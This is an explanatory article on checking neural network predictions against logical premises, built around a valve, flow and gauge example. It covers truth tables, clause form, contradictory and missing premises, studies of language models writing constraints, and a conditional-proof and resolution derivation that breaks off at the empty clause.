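# Checking neural network predictions against logical premises: how the checks are built, proved and tested

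## What it means to check a prediction against premises

A neuro-symbolic check uses logical rules to test whether a neural network's output fits a set of stated premises. The network is a statistical model that learns from examples to turn an image, a sensor reading or a sentence into numbers. Ordinary training does not ensure that those numbers satisfy any particular rule. The premises are facts and rules that the designer takes as given. A separate program compares the network's output with the premises and passes, flags or changes the prediction. This program is the "symbolic" part because it works on statements and the logical relations between them. Neuro-symbolic AI is the research field that combines such programs with neural networks.

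Predictions need checking because, as Belle and Marcus (2026) point out in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, networks produce probability distributions over possible outcomes and can therefore predict outcomes that violate known constraints. This is a serious concern where safety is at stake.

A small example shows the problem. A water pipe has a valve at one end and a gauge at the other. One camera points at the valve and another at the gauge, and a neural network processes the pictures from each. Three statements describe the situation:

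- V: the valve is open.
- F: water flows.
- G: the gauge reads above zero.

The engineers supply two rules, V→F ("if the valve is open, water flows") and F→G ("if water flows, the gauge reads above zero"). No camera sees inside the pipe, so F has no network. Suppose the valve network gives V a probability of 0.95, and the gauge network gives G a probability of 0.10. These probabilities look odd together because, under the rules, an open valve means water flows, and flowing water makes the gauge read above zero. To make this oddness exact, the check has to turn the probabilities into truth values and then work out which combinations of truth values the rules allow.

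### From a probability to a truth value

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) describes a neuron as multiplying its inputs by weights, adding the results and a constant (the bias), and passing the sum through a fixed function. The step function outputs 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), outputs a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as an estimate of a probability. If the last neuron of the valve network has a sum of 2.94, the logistic function turns it into 0.95. A sum of −2.20 in the gauge network becomes 0.10. The two probabilities for a yes-or-no question add up to 1, so the valve network gives "not open" a probability of 0.05.

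In *Position*, a conference paper in favour of symbolic checking, Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) call the confidence scores of neural networks notoriously miscalibrated. This means the valve may well be open in fewer than 95 of every 100 pictures that score 0.95.

In classical propositional logic, every statement is either true or false, so a probability such as 0.95 has to be converted to one or the other, usually with a cut-off. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the manual of the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, separates the statistical problem of estimating a probability from the practical problem of acting on it. By default, the library predicts "yes" when the probability exceeds 0.5, but the manual warns that this is wrong for most uses. A doctor looking for tumours would rather order some needless tests than miss a cancer, and so wants a much lower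 cut-off. In the manual's example from an insurance company, the best cut-off was around 0.02.

At a cut-off of 0.5, V is true and G is false, which is the combination that will break the rules. Any single cut-off from 0.10 up to just below 0.95 gives the same result. At 0.02, both atoms are true and the conflict disappears, though the networks and pictures have not changed. The choice of cut-off is therefore part of the check, even when the designer keeps the default.

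Some systems put a network's numerical outputs directly into logical formulas instead of applying a cut-off. One way to do this is fuzzy logic, which Belle describes in *On the relevance of logic for AI*. Each statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and "A and B" takes the smaller of the two degrees, so 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.4. A degree of truth is not a probability, however. If two independent events have probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, the probability of both is their product, 0.14, whereas fuzzy logic's minimum would give 0.2. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) uses the product rule to show that the right way to combine numbers depends on what they mean.

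### Atoms, connectives and "if"

V, F and G are atoms, true-or-false statements that the logic does not break down further. Connectives build larger formulas from them. "Not P" is true when P is false, "P and Q" is true when both parts are, and "P or Q" is true when at least one part is. In classical propositional logic, the truth values of the atoms determine the truth value of every formula.

The rules of the valve example use the material conditional, written P→Q, which is equivalent to "not P, or Q":

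| P | Q | P→Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The conditional V→F (if the valve is open, water flows) fails in only one row of the truth table, where the valve is open and no water flows. When the valve is closed, V→F holds whether or not water flows, since water might reach the pipe some other way. So if the network wrongly classifies an open valve as closed, the check passes whatever the network predicts about the water. This is called a vacuous pass.

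The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) warns against reading the material conditional as "implies". V→F is true when the valve is closed and the pipe is dry, but this doesn't show what would happen if someone opened the valve. "V implies F" is a claim about every situation in which V is true. An engineer who writes V→F as a premise makes a similar claim about every situation in which the check will be used. The engineer has to justify that claim from knowledge of the plumbing, because the truth table can't support it.

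Rules of this shape are common in image classification. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) gives two examples for CIFAR-100, a standard dataset of labelled pictures: every shark is a fish, and no shark is a trout. A network that labels a picture "shark" but not "fish" breaks the first rule, just as an open valve with a dry pipe breaks V→F.

### What follows from the premises

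Three atoms allow eight combinations of truth values, and the two rules sort them:

| V | F | G | V→F | F→G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | true | false | true | false |
| true | false | true | false | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | true | false |
| false | false | true | true | true |
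| false | false | false | true | true |

Both rules hold in four rows of the table, and none of these has V true and G false. That pair occurs in two other rows. F→G fails in the row where water is flowing, and V→F fails in the row where it is not. So if the rules are right, the two readings at a cut-off of 0.5 cannot both be right, whether or not water is flowing. The check therefore does not need a network that observes F.

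A set of formulas is consistent, or satisfiable, if at least one row of the table makes all of them true. The rules V→F and F→G are consistent, but adding "V" and "not G" makes the set inconsistent. Premises entail a conclusion if every row that makes all the premises true also makes the conclusion true. For example, the two rules entail V→G, and a short proof can show this without a table. Proofs and solver programs matter because each new atom doubles the number of rows, so a table for thirty atoms needs more than a billion.

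A claim can stand in three relations to a consistent set of premises.

- Entailed: from the two rules and the fact V, it follows that G. Only the row with all three atoms true is left.
- Contradicted: the same premises rule out "not G". Likewise, the two rules and the fact "not G" rule out V.
- Undetermined: the two rules alone settle nothing about G, since it is true in three of the permitted rows and false in one. Adding G as a fact still leaves V open, because the needle may have moved for some other reason.

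Designers have to decide whether a check should accept undetermined claims, which the premises neither entail nor contradict. A check that rejects only contradictions accepts them. A stricter check accepts only claims that the premises entail, so it holds back many true predictions. If the premises are inconsistent, meaning that no row of the truth table makes them all true, they entail every claim and its negation, and the check can't separate entailed claims from contradicted ones.

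Premises can entail a conclusion even if they are false. An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, all things made of gold are time-travel devices, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid, but it is not sound because its premises are false.

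The valve check can go wrong in the same way with much more plausible premises. Suppose the tank that feeds the pipe is empty. The valve is open, no water flows and the gauge reads zero. Both networks are right, but the check still reports a conflict because V→F is false. A failed check therefore shows that at least one of the two readings and two rules is wrong, but not which.

### Where the check can stand

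The simplest approach is to check the network's output without changing the network. In Kong and colleagues' system, a prediction reaches the user only if it satisfies the constraints; otherwise a conventional solver supplies the answer. On Sudoku, their main test case, checking a finished grid takes less than a microsecond, while the network takes roughly ten milliseconds to produce one. They limit their argument to problems where people can state the hard constraints, checking takes little computation compared with solving, and violations have serious consequences.

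A designer can also build the rules into the network as a final layer, so that the network never outputs a forbidden combination. *Casper* (2026) describes the aim as a layer that works with any network, needs no problem-specific engineering beyond the constraints, and guarantees that the output satisfies them. Given 0.95 for the valve and 0.10 for the gauge, such a layer would have to lower the valve's number or raise the gauge's, and the rules contain no information about which one was wrong.

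The designer can also apply the rules during training, as a penalty. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, and the designer adds a term that grows when the outputs violate a constraint. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes this as softly enforcing logical consistency. The enforcement is soft because training can leave a violation in place if that sufficiently reduces the rest of the loss. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it, since a penalty guarantees nothing about future inputs. Belle and Marcus, who favour the approach, concede that a network may not obey such knowledge after training. Two valve networks trained under a penalty would probably produce the pair 0.95 and 0.10 less often, but they could still produce it.

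Penalties are practical because training can approximate the logic with little computation, while a guarantee at run time may take far more. Designers can also combine methods. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe systems that use a constraint layer and a constraint penalty together, and an audit can follow either one.

### History, and the doubt about symbols

Odense and d'Avila Garcez note that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who proposed the artificial neuron in 1943, intended to map their model to logical operations. For example, a neuron for F can encode the rule "if V then F" with one input from V with weight 1, a bias of −1 and the step function. When V is 1, the sum is 0 and the neuron fires; when V is 0, the sum is −1 and it stays off. This is stronger than the material conditional, because it also makes F false whenever V is false. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* treats this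 difference, between logic as constraints and logic as rules or definitions, as one of the most basic divisions in the field.

Symbolic AI developed separately in the following decades. According to Belle, John McCarthy's programme was to use a formal language to write down what a system needs to know, and let a general-purpose algorithm derive what to do. The rules were readable, but people had to write them all by hand. Learned classifiers largely avoided that work but were hard to interpret, and by the end of the 1980s researchers were building hybrids. In KBANN (1989), Jude Shavlik and Geoffrey Towell turned a set of rules into a network, with supporting facts as input neurons, intermediate conclusions as hidden neurons and final conclusions as outputs. The valve rules would fit directly, with V as an input, F as a hidden neuron and G as an output. CIL²P, which Artur d'Avila Garcez and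 Gerson Zaverucha published in 1999, could also handle circular rules, which KBANN could not.

More recent systems mostly constrain the outputs of networks that have learned from data. DeepProbLog (2018) uses a network's output probabilities as the probabilities of atoms in a logic program. The neurosymbolic label now covers a much wider range of systems. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework to analyse language models that call external tools and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose mathematical proofs go through the proof checker Lean. These systems differ so much that success with one kind is weak evidence for another. AlphaProof works on statements that are already formal, whereas the valve check has to start from a photograph.

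The argument for checking predictions against premises is based on the weaknesses of neural networks used alone. Belle and Marcus list six: poor structured reasoning, a need for large amounts of data, difficulty using expert knowledge, opacity, a lack of guarantees, and failure when conditions drift away from the training data. Their evidence on reasoning comes from models of 2025 and earlier, and newer models have weakened it considerably. The point about guarantees has held up better because, as Kong and colleagues note, even 99.9% accuracy does not establish whether a particular output is correct. They also cite an example of drift. SATNet, a network with a trainable logic component, solved 98.3% of Sudoku puzzles like those in its training data but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer starting digits. NeurASP, which uses a symbolic program to solve the puzzles, satisfied every constraint.

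The main doubt about the approach concerns the qualification "given perceived inputs". In NeurASP the network only reads the digits, and if it misreads one, the solver completes the wrong puzzle. Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks whom Belle quotes, objects that the handcrafted methods of early AI worked only in well-controlled settings such as "blocks world", a scene of identically painted rectangular blocks under fixed lighting. Real objects have complicated shapes and appear in uncontrolled light. Belle replies that logic is more flexible than its critics suppose and can work with probabilities, degrees of truth and continuous quantities. This answers the objection that logic needs controlled settings, but it does not show that the network supplies the right symbols.

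Marra and colleagues, who work in the field, name this as one of its two major challenges, along with the amount of computation required. A guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the formal rules capture the requirement and each symbol has its intended meaning in the network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) points out that several assignments of meaning can satisfy the same constraints, so obeying the rules does not establish that the network uses the intended one.

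In the valve example, a reflection on the gauge's glass may lead the gauge network to give G a probability of 0.10 while the needle is well above zero. The check then raises an alarm about a pipe that is working normally. A smear on the valve camera's lens can do more harm, because if the valve network reads an open valve as closed, the check passes even when the pipe is blocked and the gauge is at zero.

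## Writing the premises down and testing them for faults

The engineers who supplied V→F and F→G could justify them from their knowledge of the plumbing. Most designers have to get their premises from other sources, and each source introduces its own kind of error.

### Where premises come from

Experts can write rules by hand. ROAD-R, a dataset of street-scene videos, has 243 hand-written requirements over 41 labels. One of them is that a traffic light cannot walk towards anything. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, point out that such rules are very simple and mostly state that one label includes or excludes another. The expert who wrote a rule can explain and correct it. But expert time is scarce, and Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, call encoding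 knowledge by hand a key bottleneck.

Physical law supports rules such as V→F even in situations the training data never covered. But the law describes an idealised pipe, and V→F assumes a full tank. Checking a law about quantities, such as "the flow in equals the flow out", also requires an SMT solver, which handles numbers as well as true-or-false atoms.

Class hierarchies are the easiest source of premises. If a taxonomy lists sharks under fish, a program can turn that link into the rule "if shark, then fish", and do the same for every other link. These rules are reliable but cover only category membership.

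A program can also mine rules from data. In constraint acquisition, it infers constraints from examples that someone has marked as allowed or forbidden. This may find regularities that no expert thought to mention, but it can't distinguish laws from coincidences. If the pipe was recorded only in months when the tank was full, V→F fits every recording, and the recordings don't show that the rule is missing a condition about the tank.

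Finally, a language model can quickly translate a plain-language description, or a whole policy document, into formulas that people can still read and correct. This is called autoformalization.

### Clause form

Most solvers for propositional logic take rules as clauses. A literal is an atom or its negation, and a clause is one or more literals joined by "or". A set of clauses that must all hold is in conjunctive normal form (CNF). The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The rule V→F becomes the clause ¬V ∨ F, and F→G becomes ¬F ∨ G.

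Longer rules take another step or two. Bortolotti and colleagues use the rule (green ∧ clear)→forward for a car at a traffic light. Replacing the arrow gives ¬(green ∧ clear) ∨ forward. Moving the negation inwards turns the "and" into an "or", which gives ¬green ∨ ¬clear ∨ forward. A rule with an "and" on the right of the arrow, such as V→(F ∧ G), becomes two clauses, ¬V ∨ F and ¬V ∨ G.

Each clause forbids exactly one pattern, the one in which all its literals are false. For example, the clause ¬V ∨ F forbids an open valve with no flow. Reading a clause as the pattern it forbids is a good way to proofread it.

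The standard file format, DIMACS, numbers the atoms, marks negation with a minus sign and ends each clause with a zero. With V as 1, F as 2 and G as 3, the valve rules look like this:

```
p cnf 3 2
-1 2 0
-2 3 0
```

The first line gives the number of atoms and the number of clauses. Clause counts grow quickly. Stating that exactly one of 100 classes holds takes one clause to require at least one class, plus one clause for each of the 4,950 pairs of classes to forbid both from holding. One of Bortolotti and colleagues' picture puzzles has only 36 atoms but needs 129,648 clauses. Nobody can proofread that many, so they have to be checked partly by testing.

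### Contradictory premises

Suppose the operator's log records the valve as open, the maintenance log records it as closed, and a program loads both entries as facts. Let X be any claim, such as "the tank is full".

1. V (premise)
2. ¬V (premise)
3. V ∨ X (from 1, because an "or" is true when one of its parts is)
4. X (from 2 and 3, because the first part is false and so the second must hold)

The same four lines prove ¬X. Logicians call this explosion, and it means that a check that accepts whatever contradictory premises entail would accept every prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered the argument in the twelfth century, though it is now named after the modern logician C. I. Lewis.

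Conflicting premises are easy to miss because of how solvers test entailment. The solver adds the negation of the claim to the premises and checks whether they can all be true together. If they can't, it reports "unsatisfiable", which means the premises entail the claim. But if the premises already conflict, the solver reports "unsatisfiable" for every claim, so every check appears to succeed. The remedy is to run the solver once on the premises alone. If it still reports "unsatisfiable", the premises conflict.

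Some conflicts appear only when a reading is added to the rules. Suppose an engineer copies a third rule, V→¬G, from the manual for a different gauge. A solver that receives only the three rules finds no fault, because all of them hold when the valve is closed and the pipe is dry. But V now implies both G and ¬G, so when the network reports an open valve, the premises contradict each other and every conclusion follows from them. The designer therefore has to test that every possible input leaves at least one permitted output. For the valve, two solver runs are enough, one with V added to the rules and one with ¬V. Buleshnyi and colleagues build this test into NeSySy, a program that generates artificial learning tasks. NeSySy uses the solver Z3 to check constraints that link inputs to outputs, and discards any that fail.

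Asking a language model to spot the contradiction is less reliable. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested ten models on contradictory descriptions of where objects lay on an invented map. The models could either infer a relation between two objects or point out the inconsistency. Over 380 samples, GPT-4o pointed out the inconsistency 15% of the time, and o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did so 98.95% of the time. Newer models may well catch every such contradiction, but a solver determines by exact search whether propositional premises are consistent.

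### Missing premises and exceptions

If the engineers forget F→G, the check has no link between the water and the gauge. It then permits an open valve, flowing water and a gauge at zero, so the suspicious pair of 0.95 and 0.10 passes. The designer can find this gap with a solver by testing, for each claim the check should settle, whether the premises are consistent with the claim and whether they are consistent with its negation. If they are consistent with both, the claim is undetermined.

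The most obvious sign of a fault is an atom that occurs in no clause. In one of Bortolotti and colleagues' tasks, a language model had to formalize the multiplication of two digits, with one atom for each candidate product from 0 to 81. Its formula left out 45 atoms, which stood for numbers such as 11 and 13 that no two digits can produce. The formula should have forced these atoms to be false, but it allowed them to be either true or false.

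Over-general rules are harder to find because they work until an unusual case arises. Suppose a plumber fits a bypass that leaves the pipe after the valve and rejoins it beyond the gauge. Let B mean "the bypass is open". When B is true, all the water goes around the gauge, so F is true but G is false, and F→G fails.

Adding B as a fact does not fix this, because V, V→F and F→G still entail G. Every row of the truth table that makes the longer list of premises true also makes the shorter list true, and G is true in all those rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls this property Monotony: if a set of premises entails a conclusion, so does any larger set that contains it. Adding the rule B→¬G as well is worse, because V and B then lead to both G and ¬G.

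In classical logic, the exception has to be written into the rule. F→G becomes (F ∧ ¬B)→G, or ¬F ∨ B ∨ G as a clause. An open valve then entails G only if ¬B is also a premise, so a sensor or person has to report whether the bypass is open. Without that report, the readings V and ¬G no longer conflict and instead entail B. This diagnosis is useful if the bypass is open, but misleading if a reflection caused the gauge network to misread the gauge. V→F needs a similar exception for the empty tank, and nobody can be sure that the list of exceptions is complete.

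Non-monotonic logics allow a conclusion to be withdrawn, because their rules state what usually holds. For example, birds usually fly but penguins usually don't, and for a penguin the more specific rule takes precedence. An engineer could keep the rule "flowing water usually moves the needle" and add a more specific one for the open bypass. This makes the premises easier to extend, but true premises no longer guarantee a true conclusion. Rules that hold only with a known probability need a different method.

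### Reasoning with sources that disagree

Sometimes nobody can resolve a contradiction in time, as when the two logs disagree while the pipe is running. In richer logics than propositional logic, such as first-order logic, no general algorithm can even decide whether a set of premises is consistent.

One cautious response is to find all the largest consistent parts of the premises and keep only what every part entails. With the two valve rules and the two conflicting log entries, these parts are the rules with V and the rules with ¬V. Both entail V→G, so it is kept, but V and G are not.

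Another option is to use a paraconsistent logic, which is any logic in which a contradiction does not entail everything. The step to line 4 above is invalid in many such logics. If V can be both true and false, V ∨ X may be true because of V alone, while X is false. But the valve check uses the same kind of step to get from V and ¬V ∨ F to F, so a reasoner without that step needs an "if" other than the material conditional.

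Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, combine a paraconsistent logic with a language model that acts as a source of facts. When the reasoner needs the value of an atom, it sends the atom to the model with two separate prompts, one asking whether the model can verify it and the other whether it can refute it. The two answers give four main outcomes:

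| Can verify | Can refute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | glut (conflicting evidence) |
| no | no | gap (no evidence) |

The program samples each of the model's answers several times and stores the majority result, so that an atom keeps the same value throughout a proof. Storing the answers preserves the logic's soundness (its proofs reach only conclusions that follow from the premises) and completeness (they reach all of them). The stored answers are one assignment of values to atoms, and the proofs of both properties hold for every assignment, including those in which the model's answers are false.

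Allen and colleagues tested the two-sided questions on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two factual benchmarks, with six models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision (the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). On the pairs that received a definite verdict, F1 was an average of 0.062 higher than with a plain "true or false?" question. But the two-sided judge gave a definite verdict on only a little over half the pairs, used about twice as many tokens and took nearly three times as long. About 30% of its results were gluts. The gain is modest for so many abstentions, and the judge given the plain question could not abstain on doubtful cases.

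A second demonstration is closer to vetting premises. Allen and colleagues wrote 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines and deliberately made some of the rules false, including one that classed benzodiazepines as non-addictive. The reasoner derived 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o about each. It found 92 gluts, among them the claim that each of 25 opioids was non-addictive, and the contradictions did not spread to the other conclusions. Because the errors were planted and often obvious, the count is weak evidence that the method would catch subtler mistakes in a real medical database. The method also depends on names that the model knows. The model can judge a claim about Valium, but it would probably return a gap for "compound7" or one particular valve.

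### When a language model writes the constraints

Bortolotti and colleagues tested having a language model, instead of an expert, write the constraints for a neural predictor. The model receives a description of the rules and a list of atoms with their meanings. It writes a formula, either directly or as a short Python program, and a converter turns the result into DIMACS format. If there is a syntax error, the model gets the error message and a chance to correct it. The finished formula goes into a final network layer that gives forbidden combinations a probability of zero.

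The benchmark has 18 tasks, including digit arithmetic, small Sudoku grids, driving decisions and severity codes for chest X-rays. Bortolotti and colleagues compared each formula with a reference formula by counting assignments of truth values. Precision is the share of assignments allowed by the tested formula that are valid, and recall is the share of valid assignments that it allows. Among eleven open-weight models, average F1 ranged from 0.040 for gemma3-27b to 0.786 for gpt-oss-120b. Average scores were higher with the Python library CPMpy (0.575) than with direct DIMACS (0.364). Bortolotti and colleagues did not test the strongest closed models, so these scores probably understate what current systems can do.

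With detailed descriptions and the best settings, gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of these were equivalent to the reference formula. Predictors that used its formulas had an average F1 less than 0.03 below that of predictors that used the reference formulas. Two smaller models failed to produce a usable formula on six and seven tasks respectively. Three of those thirteen failures were unsatisfiable formulas, which leave the layer with no permitted output.

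Vaguer descriptions did more damage. They left some rules implicit, as a non-expert might, and only about half of the usable formulas were then equivalent to the reference. Average F1 fell by 0.12 to 0.15, depending on the model. The size of the loss depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the formula | Task | Allowed assignments, relative to the reference | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
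| Too strict | Matching patterns of shapes | 0.02 times | −0.36 and −0.26 (two models) |
| Too loose | Classifying objects (CIFAR-10) | about 19 times | −0.07 and −0.06 (two models) |
| Both at once | Classifying objects (CIFAR-10) | 3.38 times | −0.55 |
| Both at once | Chest X-ray severity | 1.00 times | −0.54 |

A strict formula does harm because the layer can never output a combination that the formula excludes, however clearly the training data supports it. With a loose formula, the network can still learn the missing rule from examples. The X-ray formula allowed the right number of assignments but the wrong ones, and the predictor's F1 fell to zero. Small drops in score are harder to interpret, since even equivalent formulas sometimes lower the score by 0.09, and by up to 0.49 on Sudoku.

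Loose formulas are less safe than these accuracy figures suggest. The network learned to avoid the bad combinations on data like its training data, but it may not avoid them on other data, and a separate check that uses the same loose formula would pass them. The worst case came from the street-scene task, where the smallest of the three models, qwen3-8b, wrote a formula that allowed some forbidden combinations and ruled out some permitted ones. Every prediction the layer made on the test set satisfied that formula but broke the real rules.

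### A procedure for vetting premises

Bortolotti and colleagues could measure these errors because they had reference formulas. Two of the researchers had written and checked the formulas independently. For the smaller tasks, they also compared nearly all the formulas with a Python program on every possible assignment. A designer with a new set of premises can do something similar.

1. Define each atom in plain words, and read each clause back as the pattern it forbids.
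2. Ask a second person to formalize the same rules independently. Use a solver to look for an assignment that one version allows and the other forbids.
3. Run the solver on the premises alone, and then with every combination of inputs that can occur. Each run should come back satisfiable.
4. List the atoms that occur in no clause, and the claims that the check should settle but leaves undetermined.
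5. Replay recorded cases that are known to be correct, including rare ones such as an empty tank or an open bypass. If one fails, a rule is too strict or lacks an exception.
6. Try combinations that should never occur. If one passes, a rule is missing or too loose.
7. After any change to the rules, repeat from step 3.

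## Deriving the check by conditional proof and hypothetical syllogism

Even after the engineers have vetted V→F and F→G, the check cannot use either rule directly, because both mention F and no network outputs whether water is flowing. The check receives only V and G, so it needs the rule V→G, "if the valve is open, the gauge reads above zero", which follows from the other two by a short proof.

### The proof line by line

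A formal proof is a numbered list of formulas. Every line is a premise, an assumption, or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines. Modus ponens, the simplest rule, gives Q from P→Q and P. Conditional proof gives P→Q from a stretch of proof that assumes P and arrives at Q.

| Line | Formula | Reason | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V→F | premise | 1 |
| 2 | F→G | premise | 2 |
| 3 | V | assumption | 3 |
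| 4 | F | modus ponens, 1 and 3 | 1, 3 |
| 5 | G | modus ponens, 2 and 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 6 | V→G | conditional proof, 3 to 5 | 1, 2 |

Line 3 temporarily assumes that the valve is open, to find out what would follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* presents this as the basic idea behind such proofs: if an assumption leads to a result, we can conclude that the result holds whenever the assumption does. The last column of the table shows which lines depend on the assumption. Line 5 depends on it, but line 6 depends only on the two rules. Logicians call the step to line 6 discharging the assumption.

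After the discharge, later steps cannot use lines 3 to 5. The Open Logic Project's *Basic rules for TFL*, a chapter of a free textbook on truth-functional (propositional) logic, forbids citing an individual line from a part of the proof that has already closed. Without this rule, anyone could prove any atom from any other. In the valve proof, copying G from line 5 to a new line 7 would "prove" that the gauge always reads above zero. A check based on line 7 would raise an alarm whenever an operator closed the valve and the needle fell.

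The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why conditional proof is safe. V→G is false only when V is true and G is false. Suppose that happened while both premises were true. Lines 1 to 3 would then all be true, and so would line 5, because modus ponens never leads from true lines to a false one. But line 5 is G, so G cannot be false, and V→G must be true whenever both premises are.

The same premises also yield ¬G→¬V by modus tollens, which derives ¬P from P→Q and ¬Q. If we assume ¬G, the second rule gives ¬F, and the first then gives ¬V. This result is equivalent to V→G, and both are false only when the valve is open and the gauge is at zero.

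### One step, and the eight rows

Hypothetical syllogism takes P→Q and Q→R and gives P→R. It shortens the valve proof to three lines:

1. V→F (premise)
2. F→G (premise)
3. V→G (from 1 and 2, by hypothetical syllogism)

The six-line proof does not depend on what V, F and G mean, so it works for any three formulas. This justifies using hypothetical syllogism as a rule in its own right. We can also apply the rule repeatedly. If a lamp lights whenever the gauge reads above zero, a second application shows that V implies that the lamp lights.

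The truth table confirms the result:

| V | F | G | V→F and F→G both hold | V→G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | true |
| true | true | false | no | false |
| true | false | true | no | true |
| true | false | false | no | false |
| false | true | true | yes | true |
| false | true | false | no | true |
| false | false | true | yes | true |
| false | false | false | yes | true |

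V→G is true in all four rows where both rules hold, so the rules entail it. It is also true in two rows where one of the rules fails. In one, the valve is open and the gauge reads above zero, but the pipe is dry. In the other, the valve is closed and water is flowing, but the gauge reads zero.

V→G is therefore weaker than the two rules together, but it detects every violation that can be detected from V and G alone. Three pairs of readings satisfy V→G, and for each pair, some value of F makes both rules true. If the valve is open and the gauge reads above zero, both rules hold when water is flowing. If the valve is closed and the gauge reads zero, they hold when water is not flowing. If the valve is closed and the gauge reads above zero, they hold in either case. If the engineers later installed a flow sensor, V→G would no longer be enough, and they would have to use the original rules.

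### The deduction theorem

The step from line 5 to line 6 is an instance of a general result, the deduction theorem. For any set of premises Γ and any formulas P and C:

Γ together with P entails C exactly when Γ entails P→C.

The left side means that no row of the truth table makes Γ and P true and C false. The right side means that no row makes Γ true and P→C false. Since P→C is false only when P is true and C is false, both sides rule out the same rows.

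A matching result about proofs, rather than truth values, is harder to prove. It guarantees that a proof system with modus ponens as its only rule of inference, and no temporary assumptions, can still prove P→C whenever it can prove C from P. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gottlob Frege pointed out this result in 1910 without proving it, and the first recorded proofs are by Jacques Herbrand in 1930 and Alfred Tarski in 1933.

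The proof is a recipe for rewriting. It puts "P→" in front of every line of the original derivation and fills the gaps with instances of two axioms:

- A→(B→A)
- (A→(B→C))→((A→B)→(A→C))

Applied to the valve, and without the detours that the recipe also produces, this gives:

1. V→F (premise)
2. F→G (premise)
3. (F→G)→(V→(F→G)) (first axiom)
4. V→(F→G) (from 2 and 3, by modus ponens)
5. (V→(F→G))→((V→F)→(V→G)) (second axiom)
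6. (V→F)→(V→G) (from 4 and 5, by modus ponens)
7. V→G (from 1 and 6, by modus ponens)

V never appears as a line of its own here, so the derivation clearly doesn't depend on the valve being open, but it is also much harder to follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the full recipe to a five-line derivation and gets a thirteen-line one. An engineer can reason naturally by assuming the valve is open, because the theorem guarantees that the assumption can be eliminated.

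### Proving once and checking every picture

The deduction theorem lets the engineers prove V→G once, before the check goes into service, and store it. For each new pair of pictures, the program only has to test whether V is true and G is false, without giving F a value. With a cut-off of 0.5, readings of 0.95 for V and 0.10 for G meet that condition, so the program flags them.

The theorem also helps with the exceptions. Let T mean "the tank is full" and B, as before, "the bypass is open". The more careful rules are (V ∧ T)→F and (F ∧ ¬B)→G. Assuming V, T and ¬B gives F and then G, and discharging all three assumptions gives (V ∧ T ∧ ¬B)→G.

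Alternatively, the engineers could list T and ¬B as premises and derive the shorter rule V→G. Both derivations are valid, but premises are fixed when the rule is proved, whereas the program tests the rule's conditions for every input. If the tank runs dry, the shorter check raises false alarms. The longer one does not, provided a level sensor reports that T is false. Facts that can change while the check is running therefore belong in the "if" part of the derived rule.

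Adding a premise never invalidates an earlier proof, because classical logic is monotonic, but withdrawing or correcting one may. The "rests on" column then shows which stored rules need a new proof. If the engineers correct F→G, for example, they have to derive V→G again, but they can keep any rule that rests only on V→F.

### Hypothetical syllogism as resolution

In clause form, the valve rules are ¬V ∨ F and ¬F ∨ G. Resolution is a rule for deriving the clause A ∨ B from the clauses A ∨ X and B ∨ ¬X. If both starting clauses are true, then A must be true when X is false, and B must be true when X is true, so A ∨ B is true in either case.

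In the valve clauses, F corresponds to X. Resolution removes F and leaves ¬V ∨ G, which is V→G in clause form. Hypothetical syllogism is therefore the same step as resolution on two-literal clauses. Conversely, any resolution step on two-literal clauses can be read as a hypothetical syllogism. The clauses A ∨ X and B ∨ ¬X are equivalent to ¬A→X and X→B, and chaining these gives ¬A→B, which is A ∨ B in clause form.

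Modus ponens is also a case of resolution, in which one of the clauses has a single literal: V and ¬V ∨ F give F. So is modus tollens, since ¬G and ¬F ∨ G give ¬F. A program can therefore replace several textbook rules with one. To test whether the premises entail V→G, it adds the negation of that formula, which amounts to the two clauses V and ¬G, and looks for a contradiction:

1. ¬V ∨ F (premise)
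2. ¬F ∨ G (premise)
3. V (from the negated conclusion)
4. ¬G (from the negated conclusion)
5. F (from 1 and 3)
6. G (from 2 and 5)
7. the empty clause (from 4 and 6)

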